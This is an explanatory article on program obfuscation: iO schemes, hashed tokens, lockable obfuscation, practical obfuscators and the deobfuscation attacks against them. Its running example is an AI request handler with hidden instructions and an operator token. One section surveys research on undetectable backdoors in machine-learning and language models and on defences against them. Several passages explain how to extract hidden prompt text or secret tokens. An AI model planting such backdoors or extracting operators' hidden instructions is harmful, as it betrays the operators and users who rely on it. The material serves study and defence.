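Each multiplication also changes the secret vector that protects the encoding. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, explained why this change is necessary. If every input used the same secret and the same public matrix, a user could encode two inputs, subtract one encoding from the other, and recover the secret. Giving each input its own public matrix would prevent this, but the program would then grow exponentially with the input length.

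The scheme directly protects only functions whose outputs look random. To cover other programs, the obfuscator combines each output with a hash of the input, and the user removes the hash afterwards. The security proof treats this hash as an idealized object.

The Zero Knowledge podcast's write-up of an interview with the team, *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit takes over 6 hours and produces a 50 GB result. A 4-bit circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a user can learn everything it does by running it 16 times. These figures also come from an unfinished implementation. In June 2025, Suegami said that it encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, supported only linear operations on encrypted data, and left out the hash step. He added that its parameters might be too optimistic for security.

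### What the June 2026 estimate says about the rest

In the June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO*, Suegami and colleagues estimate that their matrix products are at least 2<sup>118</sup> times faster than the older transformation from functional encryption to iO, and that they take less than 10<sup>−31</sup> % of the total evaluation time.

That percentage, one part in 10<sup>33</sup>, is a good result for the transformation, but it implies that the rest of the evaluation would be impractically slow. If the matrix products took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10<sup>24</sup> seconds, or about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> years, over two million times the age of the universe. A billion machines sharing the work perfectly would still need some 30 million years. Real matrix products take much longer than a nanosecond, so the true total would be higher.

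The factor of 2<sup>118</sup> needs similar care. If both published bounds are close to the true values, the old transformation took roughly 330 times as long as all the other work together. Removing it would make the whole evaluation about 330 times faster, because the other work is unchanged. That work is still prohibitively slow. Suegami and colleagues acknowledge that iO remains far from practical and that decryption is still the main bottleneck.

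### The attacks on evasive LWE

Diamond iO's security proof needs more than ordinary LWE. In LWE, an attacker sees a public matrix B and the vector sB + e, where s is secret and e is a small error, and the assumption is that this vector looks random. The user of a Diamond iO program also gets hints. A hint is a matrix K of small numbers, unrelated to the handler's token, that satisfies BK = P for some chosen matrix P. Multiplying the vector by K gives

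(sB + e)K = sP + eK

which is close to sP because e and K are both small.

The evasive LWE assumption is that this multiplication is the only useful thing a hint allows. More exactly, if sB + e and sP + e′, with a fresh error e′, look random together, then sB + e still looks random to someone who also has K. In the public-coin version, all the random choices made in producing P are public. Diamond iO needs the private-coin version, in which some of those choices stay secret.

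Cryptographers designed evasive LWE to avoid zeroizing attacks. But in *Evasive LWE Assumptions* (December 2024), Brzuska, Ünal and Woo constructed counterexamples to three private-coin variants. In 2025, Hsieh, Jain and Lin found zeroizing attacks on private-coin versions and proposed a lattice-based iO scheme that relies on a new assumption instead. In *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* (2025), Agrawal, Modi and colleagues attacked the assumptions behind two recent constructions. One came from the first posted version of Agrawal, Kumari and Yamada's *Compact Pseudorandom Functional Encryption from Evasive LWE*, which supplies the functional encryption idea used in Diamond iO. The other came from *Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications*, by Branco, Döttling and colleagues.

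Agrawal, Modi and colleagues also gave the first attacks on public-coin versions. Their attack on the original public-coin assumption works only for parameters they call unnatural, where the errors are larger in the condition than in the conclusion.

These attacks refute assumptions as researchers had stated them. A proof that starts from a false assumption gives no assurance, but nobody has used these attacks to recover a secret from a Diamond iO program. Suegami replied in the June 2025 talk that either of two changes would block the attacks. One is to add rounding, as Agrawal, Kumari and Yamada did in their updated version. The other is to use one fixed, honestly designed pseudorandom function inside the scheme, so that the assumption no longer has to hold for functions built to defeat it.

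Both remedies are reasonable responses to the known attacks, but neither gives much reason to think that no other attacks exist. In the same talk, Suegami reported that the pseudorandom function first designed for the implementation could not be proven secure, so the second remedy was not yet in place. The June 2026 revision still assumes private-coin evasive LWE.

Diamond iO also depends on a newer assumption called all-product LWE. A Diamond iO program builds the secret for each input by multiplying matrices from one small set, and the assumption is that the resulting encodings for all possible inputs still look random together. Products of small matrices might leave a pattern, which an attacker could look for by arranging the outputs in a table with the first half of the input down the side and the second half along the top. If each output comes from a product of narrow matrices, the table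 has low rank, meaning that a few rows determine the rest, whereas a random table almost certainly does not. In *Matrix PRFs*, Chen, Hhan and colleagues (2019) used attacks of this sort against pseudorandom functions that simple matrix programs can compute. Suegami and colleagues argue that all-product LWE avoids the attack, but other cryptographers have had little time to test it.

### The 64-bit target

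The Machina iO team is part of PSE, a research group within the Ethereum Foundation. PSE's 2026 *Machina iO* roadmap set a third-quarter target of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits, with a presentation at the Devcon conference. A May copy listed the roadmap as 10% complete overall. In an April version, PSE allowed for either the program or a concrete estimate of the hardware and time it would need.

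There is no public sign that the team met the target. On 25 August 2026, with five weeks of the quarter left, the newest entry in PSE's *indistinguishability obfuscation* blog listing was a series from May about decryption keys for encrypted computation. The team had missed dates before. In their 2025 project plan, *MachinaIO*, Suegami and Bottazzi marked the scheme's design and a toy implementation as complete, but not the milestones from August onward.

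For input-handling code, 64 bits would be a small step, since it is half the length of K, or eight characters of a request. For larger programs, the team plans to obfuscate only a small gatekeeper. The user would run the main program on encrypted data and submit the encrypted result with a proof that the computation was correct. The gatekeeper would check the proof and decrypt the result. The overhead of obfuscation would then be largely independent of the program's size, but suitable proofs take more than 10 KB, which is over 1,250 times the 64-bit target.

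Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, describe the missing pieces as technically concrete. They include practical ways to check such proofs and to compute a pseudorandom function inside the obfuscated program. According to the project plan, the security proof also requires some parameters to grow on the order of 2<sup>L</sup> for an L-bit input. The team intends to use smaller ones until it builds a production system, on the grounds that falling short of the proof does not by itself expose the program to a concrete attack. That is sensible for a research project, but a vendor that shipped a program with the smaller parameters would lose the guarantee that sets iO apart from ordinary obfuscation.

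### A rival claim that relies on hardware

In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) claim the first practical demonstration of iO, with very small overheads. They give the user a tamper-proof hardware module that stores a secret key of fixed size, and build the rest from standard cipher components. Their security proof also makes heuristic assumptions about those components. They tested the method on C-17, a standard benchmark circuit with six gates and five input bits, which allow only 32 possible inputs.

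HardCODE calls its goal hardware-based iO, which differs from iO as Barak and colleagues defined it. In the original definition, the attacker holds the entire obfuscated program, and only mathematics keeps them from understanding it. A HardCODE attacker holds everything except the key, and the guarantee lasts only while the key stays inside the hardware module. The Machina iO team wants iO precisely so that users no longer have to trust secure hardware.

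HardCODE may still be useful, because a module that protects one short key is simpler to build than one that runs a whole request handler, and the same module could serve many programs. But the vendor would have to put a module in every user's machine, and a user who extracted a module's key could undo the protection that depended on it.

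## Hiding a secret token or a list of forbidden inputs

The example handler can keep its token K out of its code without iO or special hardware. When building the program, the vendor picks a random string s, called a salt, and computes H(s, K). H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short digest that nobody knows how to reverse. The shipped handler contains s and the digest but not K. When a user submits a token t, the handler computes H(s, t) and compares it with the stored digest. The check takes about a microsecond and adds about 48 bytes to the program. Login systems have long stored passwords this way.

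The salt is meant to stop an attacker from preparing one table of digests and using it against every product. It hides nothing by itself, because the attacker can read it.

### What the proofs assume

The token check is a point function, and to hide it, a hash must do more than resist reversal. Suppose f is a one-way function, and let g(a, b) = (f(a), b). Then g is also one-way, because recovering its whole input would require inverting f, but it reveals b, which is half of its input. Canetti therefore looked for hash functions that hide all partial information in *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (1997).

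Canetti's solution relied on nonstandard number-theoretic assumptions. Other researchers proved results for a random oracle, an imaginary hash function that returns a fresh random digest for every new input. *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) instead uses a very strong one-way permutation, a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. The proof uses a slightly relaxed form of the virtual black box that is still impossible to achieve for programs in general. If the secret is uniformly random, as K is, an ordinary one-way permutation is enough.

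A vendor would probably use SHA-256 as the hash, but none of this proves that SHA-256 is secure. The case for it rests on treating it as a random oracle and on more than twenty years of failed attempts to reverse it. That is still much better support than Diamond iO has.

All of these results protect a secret only to the extent that it is hard to guess. If the most likely value has probability p, q guesses succeed with probability at most q × p. An attacker with only black-box access can guess too, but a server can lock the account after ten wrong guesses. No such limit applies once the attacker has copied the digest.

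Suppose an attacker can compute ten billion hashes per second, an assumed round figure.

| Secret | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| The token K | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> years |
| A four-digit code | 10,000 | 1 microsecond |
| One word from a large English dictionary | 500,000 | 50 microseconds |
| Three words in a row, from the 20,000 commonest | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 13 minutes |

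A billion such machines would still need about a trillion years to find K. Hashing therefore prevents attackers from reading the token out of the code, provided the vendor chose it at random.

Hiding the token does not prevent tampering, because an attacker can still reverse the comparison in a copy of the handler. The vendor can make that change useless by using a key derived from the token K to encrypt whatever the tools need. The handler then contains a point function with a longer output, and a wrong token produces only scrambled data. *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* (Canetti and Dakdouk, 2008) gives constructions in which learning anything about the hidden output is essentially as hard as finding the key by exhaustive search.

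### Why filters fit badly

A vendor might want to hide a list of banned words in the same way, by storing a digest of each word. This fails because an attacker can recover every word on the list with one pass through a dictionary, as the table shows.

A deliberately slow hash helps only a little. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, one processor can go through the dictionary in 14 hours, and an attacker can rent many processors. The handler also has to compute the slow hash for every word it checks, which takes 20 seconds for a 200-word request. Giving each of 1,000 banned words its own salt would force the attacker to repeat the search for each entry, but the handler would then take over five hours to check the same request.

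Hiding a list also raises a theoretical difficulty, because several hidden points that are each secure alone might not be secure together. Canetti and Dakdouk found that the definitions of obfuscation then in use did not guarantee security even under very weak forms of composition. They proposed a stronger definition that still holds when obfuscated programs are combined in an appropriate way.

The bigger practical problem is that ordinary cryptographic hashes match only exact strings. They are designed so that changing one letter of a word changes its whole digest. The handler can convert requests to lower case and strip punctuation before hashing, and the vendor can add common misspellings to the list. But an eight-letter word has 200 variants with one letter replaced and 17,500 with two replaced, and nobody can list all the ways to paraphrase a forbidden request. Some systems instead use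 hashes that give similar inputs the same value, as Apple did for matching images.

Even a perfect obfuscator could not fully hide what a filter blocks if the filter also caught paraphrases. Such a filter has to react to many inputs that people can easily think of, so an attacker can discover much of what it blocks by trying them.

### Comparing after a computation

In 2017 two groups independently found a way to hide a much larger class of checks. Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, consider a program that first applies some efficient function f to its input and then compares the result with a target y:

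CC[f, y](x) = 1 if f(x) = y, and 0 otherwise

A point function is the special case in which f returns its input unchanged. In *Lockable Obfuscation*, Goyal, Koppula and Waters call the target value the lock. Their obfuscated program releases a hidden message if the computation produces that value, and otherwise returns a rejection.

Both constructions rely on ordinary LWE, not the disputed "evasive" version. If the vendor chooses the lock value at random and independently of everything else, nobody can efficiently distinguish the obfuscated program from a dummy built from only the sizes of the program and the message. This hides f as well as y, whereas hashing the token leaves the rest of the code readable. For example, the handler could decode a request and combine characters from several places into a token, and an attacker would not learn which characters it used.

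The method covers conjunctions, which check that certain positions of the input hold certain values and ignore the rest. A 2017 implementation obfuscated a 32-bit conjunction in 7 minutes and ran it in 43 milliseconds. That is far faster than the iO experiments, but the security level was only 53 bits. If each step of an attack took as little computation as one hash, the attacker assumed above would need about ten days.

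The target must still be unpredictable, even to someone who knows f. As the cryptographer Kamil Kluczniak notes, this limits lockable obfuscation to evasive functions, which return 0 with all but negligible probability on any input chosen without knowledge of the secret.

A content classifier can't meet this condition. If f returns "banned" or "allowed", the attacker has only two targets to try. The vendor could make f return a long random string whenever the classifier flags an input, but f would then contain the string, so anyone who knows f could predict the target. In effect, the unpredictable part has to come from the person making the request. Lockable obfuscation therefore suits tokens, licence codes and hidden patterns, but does little to protect code that classifies requests by their meaning.

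### The auditing objection

Someone inspecting code protected by lockable obfuscation can't tell a program with a hidden message from a dummy that always rejects. If a supplier hid a harmful instruction behind a secret trigger, a customer could read every line and run a billion tests without finding it.

The objection is weak against a plain hashed token. An auditor can't tell which token matches, but can see from the code that a match gives access to the operator tools and does nothing else. Encrypting what the tools need makes tampering harder, but it also stops the auditor from checking what a match unlocks. The vendor could give the auditor K in confidence to decrypt and check the contents. With lockable obfuscation, even this would not be enough, because f is hidden too and other inputs might also open the lock.

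An auditor can refuse any component that nobody can read. This rule is reasonable for ordinary software, where a large scrambled block is easy to notice. It is harder to apply to AI systems, because many of them use trained models as filters, and nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

### Backdoors in trained models

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a dishonest supplier could hide in a model. In their example, a bank buys a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The supplier keeps a key that shows how to change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it.

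"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can use digital signatures to put a backdoor into any model. Someone who can only send queries cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even someone who has seen backdoored inputs can't produce new ones. This result does not cover an inspector who has the weights.

They proved undetectability against inspectors who have both the weights and the training data for only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The supplier trains these models correctly and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that a continuous version of LWE is hard. The proof for the networks assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which means it is hard to find a hidden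 direction in noisy data when only a few coordinates contribute to it.

Undetectable does not necessarily mean useful to the attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the LWE-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. Their own construction gives the key holder a provable advantage and works for deep networks, under three conditions:

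- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

The key is a list of numbers that the supplier can add to any input while barely changing the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only roughly √(m/n) in distinguishing the altered model from a clean one. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the advantage is about 0.1 before constants and logarithmic factors. This is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

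*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method but needs more assumptions. It assumes that iO and one-way functions exist, and that honest suppliers also obfuscate their finished networks with iO, because otherwise the obfuscation itself would set the altered model apart. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, which is hard to dispute given how much computation iO requires. Bogdanov and colleagues add that honest models containing obfuscated circuits are rather contrived.

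Draguns and colleagues (2024) hid a behaviour in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, by building cryptographic functions into its weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient inspector can trigger the hidden behaviour even with full access to the weights, but the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability. An inspector might therefore be able to tell that a model is suspicious without learning what it would do.

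### Defending without finding the backdoor

One defense is to remove a backdoor without looking for it, as *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of failing, so the answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

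The idea also extends to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or some other well-structured functions. This assumption is about the real-world task, so the supplier can make the model itself malicious in any way. But nobody has shown that deciding whether a request is harmful has this structure, and the result probably doesn't cover language filters.

Another approach is to detect the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and changes the function's output on the trigger and on at most a small fraction of other inputs. The defender is given either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it has. An efficient defence exists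 if the class of functions the attacker chooses from is efficiently learnable from examples. For general polynomial-size circuits, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and related cryptographic tools make an efficient defence impossible. The game favours the defender in one respect, because its trigger is random and a real attacker would choose the trigger.

The danger also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. If training installs a secret trigger rule this way, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to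 learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 trigger examples and inputs that were lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than chance on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

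The defender still needs labelled examples of the trigger, which are difficult to get if nobody knows that a trigger exists. The result is most useful to a company that trains its own filter on data from outsiders. It does not protect a company that accepts finished weights, because the supplier could have edited them directly or tampered with the randomness used in training.

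## Obfuscating compilers and the tools that undo them

The provable methods protect secrets that are hard to guess, such as the token K, but they leave most of a request handler readable or take far too long to run. Vendors who ship request handlers therefore use practical obfuscators, which apply rewriting rules with no proof of security. Researchers have built an attack on nearly every rule.

Tigress and Obfuscator-LLVM, both free, dominate the recent research that De Sutter and colleagues surveyed. Tigress rewrites C source code. Obfuscator-LLVM works inside LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and changes the intermediate form of a program before the compiler turns it into machine code. Commercial protectors such as VMProtect, Themida and Code Virtualizer work on compiled Windows programs, and DexGuard protects Android apps.

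### Names, strings and false branches

Renaming replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones:

```
before:  if length(request) > L: refuse
after:   if f1(v1) > v2: f2
```

Renaming identifiers adds no run-time overhead. It is most useful in languages such as Java and JavaScript, whose shipped programs keep many of the programmer's names, while a C compiler usually discards them. Renaming leaves the structure of the code intact, and the obfuscator can't rename the operating system's functions, so an attacker can still find where the input handler opens a file or a network connection.

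String encryption hides readable text, such as the hidden instructions:

```
before:  send "Never discuss ..." + request to the model
after:   text = decode(9F 02 C7 ..., key)
         send text + request to the model
```

Decoding the text takes one extra pass over it. Encoding the text stops someone who searches the program file for readable sentences, but not someone who pauses the program at the last line with a debugger. Decoding a string in pieces and erasing each piece after use, as some programs do, doesn't help here because the model needs all the instructions at once.

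An opaque predicate adds a branch that the program never takes:

```
v = any whole number
if v × (v − 1) is even:
    if length(request) > L: refuse
else:
    run junk code
```

Obfuscator-LLVM inserts tests that check whether the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) includes an example. The product is always even because one of the two numbers must be even. This remains true when computer arithmetic wraps around at 2<sup>32</sup>, because 2<sup>32</sup> is also even.

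The test x² ≥ 0, which Mohseni and colleagues also list as a common pattern, is less safe. A 32-bit signed integer can't hold 50,000², so the result wraps around to −1,794,967,296. An obfuscator that used this test without limiting x would sometimes make the handler run the junk code.

The program runs a few extra instructions each time it reaches an opaque predicate. An attacker can remove the predicate by using an automatic solver to check whether the product can ever be odd. If the solver proves that it can't, a tool can delete the junk branch.

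### Disguised arithmetic

Mixed boolean-arithmetic (MBA) expressions combine ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits, to make a simple calculation look complicated. One common identity is

x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2(x ∧ y)

Here x ⊕ y has a 1 wherever the bits of x and y differ, and x ∧ y has a 1 wherever both are 1. The two sides of the identity agree at every bit position. If both bits are 0, both sides are 0. If exactly one bit is 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1 + 0. If both bits are 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0 + 2. Multiplying each position by its place value and adding the results proves the identity for whole numbers.

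Suppose that L is 700 and the obfuscator splits it into 400 and 300:

```
before:  if length(request) > 700: refuse
after:   a = 400, b = 300
         if length(request) > (a ⊕ b) + 2 × (a ∧ b): refuse
```

In binary, 400 is 110010000 and 300 is 100101100. Their ⊕ is 010111100, or 188, and their ∧ is 100000000, or 256. The limit is then 188 + 2 × 256 = 700, as before.

This version is too weak to ship, because an optimizing compiler would calculate the 700 before the program runs and remove the disguise. De Sutter and colleagues found several papers that used the ordinary compiler gcc as an attack tool for this reason. A better obfuscator applies the identities to values that change while the program runs. It replaces one addition with about four simple operations, a modest overhead that grows when the obfuscator nests one identity inside another.

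Simple algebra can undo a large class of these expressions. Suppose an expression E adds up fixed multiples of ⊕, ∧ and "or" operations on x and y. However long it is, it must equal

p·x + q·y + r·(x ∧ y)

for some fixed numbers p, q and r, because each bitwise operation treats every position alike. An attacker can find these numbers with three evaluations: E(1, 0) is p, E(0, 1) is q, and E(1, 1) is p + q + r. For the identity above, the answers are 1, 1 and 2. So p and q are 1, r is 0, and the expression is x + y.

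The shortcut fails if the obfuscator multiplies bitwise results together, because a product mixes different bit positions. The attacker then needs a more general simplifier or a different kind of attack, and the program needs more instructions for each calculation.

### Flattening and virtualization

Control-flow flattening breaks a function into blocks and puts them all under one dispatcher, which uses a state variable to choose the next block:

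```
state = 1
repeat:
    state 1: if length(request) > L: state = 2, else: state = 3
    state 2: refuse and stop
    state 3: if request carries K: state = 4, else: state = 5
    state 4: grant operator tools and stop
    state 5: send hidden instructions + request to the model and stop
```

Flattening changes the handler's diagram from two tests in sequence to five blocks side by side. The Virus Bulletin paper *Don't flatten yourself* points out that all flattened functions look the same apart from the number of blocks. For each block, the program has to perform an extra assignment and go through the dispatcher once.

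The attacker can easily list which state follows which and redraw the original diagram, because the state numbers here are plain constants. An obfuscator can make this harder by calculating the next address from opaque predicates at run time, as the Pandora ransomware does. One response is *SATURN* (2019), a deobfuscation tool based on LLVM. Its goals include recovering the control flow of a protected program, detecting opaque predicates and producing cleaned code that still runs.

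Virtualization goes further by translating the handler into a private instruction set and shipping an interpreter for it:

```
code = 41, 07, 700, 93, ...
repeat: read the next number in code
    41: measure the request
    07: load the number that follows
    93: refuse if the first value is larger than the second
    ...
```

A disassembler now shows the interpreter, and the handler's logic is stored as a list of numbers. The attacker first has to work out what each number means, and the vendor can change the meanings in every release. Virtualizing twice produces an interpreter that runs another interpreter.

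Virtualization usually slows a program more than the other methods do because the interpreter has to fetch, decode and carry out each private instruction. According to *VMHunt* (2018), this is partly why developers usually virtualize only key parts of a program, such as security checks and encryption keys. A request handler is a fairly good candidate. If its checks took a microsecond and each layer of virtualization made them 30 times slower, two layers would bring them to just under a millisecond, which a user waiting for a model wouldn't notice. But a filter that scans long documents could become annoyingly slow.

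### Tracing and symbolic execution

An attacker who has recorded a trace of the protected handler can apply taint analysis, in which a tool marks the data that came from the request, follows it through the trace and discards instructions that neither use it nor affect the output. This can remove much of an interpreter's bookkeeping.

A program can make tracing harder by checking for a debugger, though an attacker can patch out that check unless other code guards it. It can also pass information through its choice of branch instead of by copying data, and a simple taint tool doesn't follow that kind of flow. The larger weakness of tracing is that it covers only code that runs, so if the attacker sends only ordinary requests, no trace contains the operator branch.

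Symbolic execution finds the missing inputs. It gives the request's length and token the unknown values n and t, and splits the analysis in two at every test that depends on them. The example handler has three paths:

- If n > L, it refuses.
- If n ≤ L and t = K, it grants the operator tools.
- If n ≤ L and t ≠ K, it calls the model.

A solver then looks for values that satisfy the conditions on each path. The second path contains the equation t = K, so the solver returns the token almost immediately. If the handler stores only a digest of K, the solver has to reverse the hash, which current solvers can't do in practice.

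The method is also limited because the number of paths can grow exponentially, and large programs call libraries and system functions with many paths of their own. Most current tools therefore mix symbolic values with concrete ones, and run system calls on the concrete values.

### What the 2016 experiments found

In *Code Obfuscation Against Symbolic Execution Attacks* (2016), Banescu, Collberg and colleagues measured how well the main transformations resist symbolic execution. Their first experiment used 48 single-function C programs of 11 to 24 lines. They protected every program in 39 ways, 30 with Tigress and nine with Obfuscator-LLVM, and ran the symbolic execution tool KLEE ten times on each version. KLEE succeeded in finding inputs that reached all the reachable code against every transformation.

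The transformations slowed KLEE for different reasons. Encoded constants and opaque predicates had little effect, because KLEE could calculate or rule out what they added. Flattening increased the number of solver queries about a hundredfold and made them roughly ten times larger, although it enlarged the programs less than any other method. Disguised arithmetic made the queries about 20 times larger. Virtualization mostly gave KLEE more instructions to interpret, and applying it twice caused a much larger slowdown. Flattening or virtualizing last worked better, because the dispatcher or interpreter then covered the code that earlier steps had added.

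The second experiment was closer to a search for the token K. It used more than 5,000 generated programs. Each computed a function of its input and printed a message if the result matched the function's value for 12345. The attacker had an hour to find an input that produced the message. Besides KLEE, Banescu and colleagues used angr, which can analyse compiled programs directly.

| Protection | Mean slowdown of KLEE | Mean slowdown of angr |
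|---|---|---|
| Encoded constants | 0.99 | 2.22 |
| 16 opaque predicates | 1.03 | 2.25 |
| Disguised arithmetic | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| Flattening | 1.22 | 4.45 |
| Virtualization | 2.08 | 8.85 |

These are poor results for the defender. On average, KLEE took only about twice as long on a virtualized program as on an unprotected one. The averages cover only programs that the tools solved within the hour, so they understate the protection wherever a tool ran out of time. KLEE also started from C code, which an outsider normally doesn't have, so the figures for angr are probably closer to a real attack. The programs were also tiny and used Tigress's default settings, and Banescu and colleagues avoided some options because KLEE couldn't process the resulting code.

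Other cases were harder for the attacker. Mohseni and colleagues repeat an example from Banescu's later work in which the solving time rose about 58-fold, from about 7.5 to 438 seconds. The program contained a simple, non-cryptographic hash function, which Banescu had virtualized and then flattened. The attacker still finished in just over seven minutes. Both times are for solving the conditions on one path, so they show how hard one set of equations became and don't show how long a program typically takes to break.

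All these figures are now dated. The 2016 experiments used hardware of that time and KLEE built on LLVM 3.4, and both obfuscators and solvers have changed since. According to *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025), symbolic execution alone often struggles with modern obfuscation, although an earlier survey found it highly effective against most protections in real use. Newer experiments have largely used language models. Mohseni and colleagues tested them on code that Tigress and Obfuscator-LLVM had flattened or filled with opaque predicates.

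### Making symbolic execution expensive

Banescu and colleagues noticed that none of the 39 configurations added paths that depended on the input. The tools inserted many branches, but the solver could show that each went only one way. Their proposed remedy is a range divider, a test that can go either way and leads to two different-looking pieces of code that do the same thing:

```
for each character c in the token:
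    if c > 42: update the checksum
    else:      update the checksum by a disguised route
```

If a range divider has ρ branches and the program reaches it τ times, it creates ρ<sup>τ</sup> paths. For a 16-byte token, with the divider reached once per byte, two branches give 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536 paths, and 256 branches, one for each possible byte, give 256<sup>16</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Each added branch makes the program larger but hardly slower, since each character follows only one branch. A handler that makes a single comparison gets little protection, because τ is 1.

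*How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* (2019) tests a similar defence built from loops. A program can copy a byte b by setting a counter to zero and adding 1 to it b times. This takes at most 255 additions per byte, but the loop has 256 possible lengths, and five such loops on independent bytes give about 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> combinations. KLEE found the secret in all ten unprotected test programs but in none of the protected versions, even with 24 hours for each. The loops were also designed to survive taint analysis, which might otherwise have removed them as irrelevant.

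Banescu and colleagues went further and let the obfuscated program behave incorrectly on some inputs. The vendor states a condition that valid inputs satisfy, and the obfuscator uses it as a key to encode a virtualized program. If an input fails the condition, the program decodes into nonsense. When they protected a program that checks for the input 12345, the time KLEE needed to find that input rose from 0.5 seconds to 4,980 seconds.

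That is a 10,000-fold slowdown, but the secret was weak. An attacker who suspected a five-digit number could try all 100,000 in under 17 minutes, at ten milliseconds each, while KLEE needed 83 minutes. Banescu and colleagues recommend adding protection only up to the point where guessing inputs takes less effort than analysing the code. For the limit L, very little protection is needed to reach that point.

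The method also suits only the operator branch of a request handler. The rest of the handler has to respond sensibly to any request, so the vendor can't let it fail on unexpected ones. Only someone with K should reach the operator branch, and using K as the decoding key there would have much the same effect as encrypting the operator tools.

### Learning a fragment from samples

Path explosion doesn't stop program synthesis, which doesn't analyze how the code works. Program synthesis runs a small fragment on many inputs, records the outputs, and searches for a short expression that produces the same outputs. If a page of obfuscated instructions returns 3 for (1, 2), 24 for (13, 11) and 700 for (400, 300), the search will soon try x + y.

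*Syntia* (Blazytko, Contag and colleagues, 2017) divides an execution trace into windows and uses Monte Carlo tree search to find an expression for each one. The search builds candidate expressions step by step, mostly exploring those whose outputs come closest to the obfuscated code's. Syntia recovered 489 of 500 random MBA expressions and more than 94% of the arithmetic handlers, the parts of an interpreter that carry out individual instructions, in VMProtect and Themida. Later tools improved the search. QSynth (2020) looks up expressions in a precomputed table, and Xyntia (2021) replaces the tree search with a simpler and faster local search.

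Synthesis is a serious threat to disguised arithmetic because it depends only on the function a fragment computes. Extra instructions don't affect it, so the defender has to make the function itself more complicated. Synthesis can also give wrong answers, because agreement on samples isn't a proof. A fragment that returns x + y except when x equals K would look like plain addition in any realistic number of random tests, and the attacker would miss the important case. An attacker can sometimes check a result with a solver, but then the complexity of the original expression matters again.

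Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues (2021) designed an obfuscator called Loki in response to all these attacks. They argued that earlier defences either slowed programs too much or could be removed by an optimizing compiler, and that most blocked one attack but left the attacker free to use another. The final version of the paper, *Loki*, appeared in 2022.

Loki is a form of virtualization. Each handler in its interpreter contains several operations, and a key in the private code selects the one that takes effect. To defeat synthesis, Loki also merges several steps of the original program into one more complex operation. Its MBA expressions come from an automatic generator that checks them formally, so an attacker can't collect a short list of rewriting rules and apply them in reverse. In tests by Schloegel and colleagues, synthesis succeeded on only 19% of handlers.

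The Loki paper also reports less overhead than comparable defences, but the program still has to run an interpreter and the extra operations in every handler. Loki is therefore better suited to a short token check than to a whole client.

### Why strength is hard to state

Vendors choosing between these methods have no accepted way to measure how many hours of work each one adds for an attacker. De Sutter and colleagues revise two of the older criteria. They define potency as the degree to which a protection hampers a particular analysis of whatever it protects, and resilience as its ability to withstand attacks on the protection itself. A protection's potency therefore depends on the analysis used against it. String encryption, for example, is very effective against a text search but useless against a debugger paused at the right line, so an average of the two potencies would be meaningless.

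In *Predicting the Resilience of Obfuscated Code Against Symbolic Execution Attacks*, Banescu, Collberg and Pretschner (2017) trained statistical models to predict how long symbolic execution would take. Cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent routes through a program, was far less useful for this than features of the equations that the solver receives, such as whether the variables fall into separate clusters or are all linked. Equations with linked variables are harder to solve because a choice for one variable affects many others.

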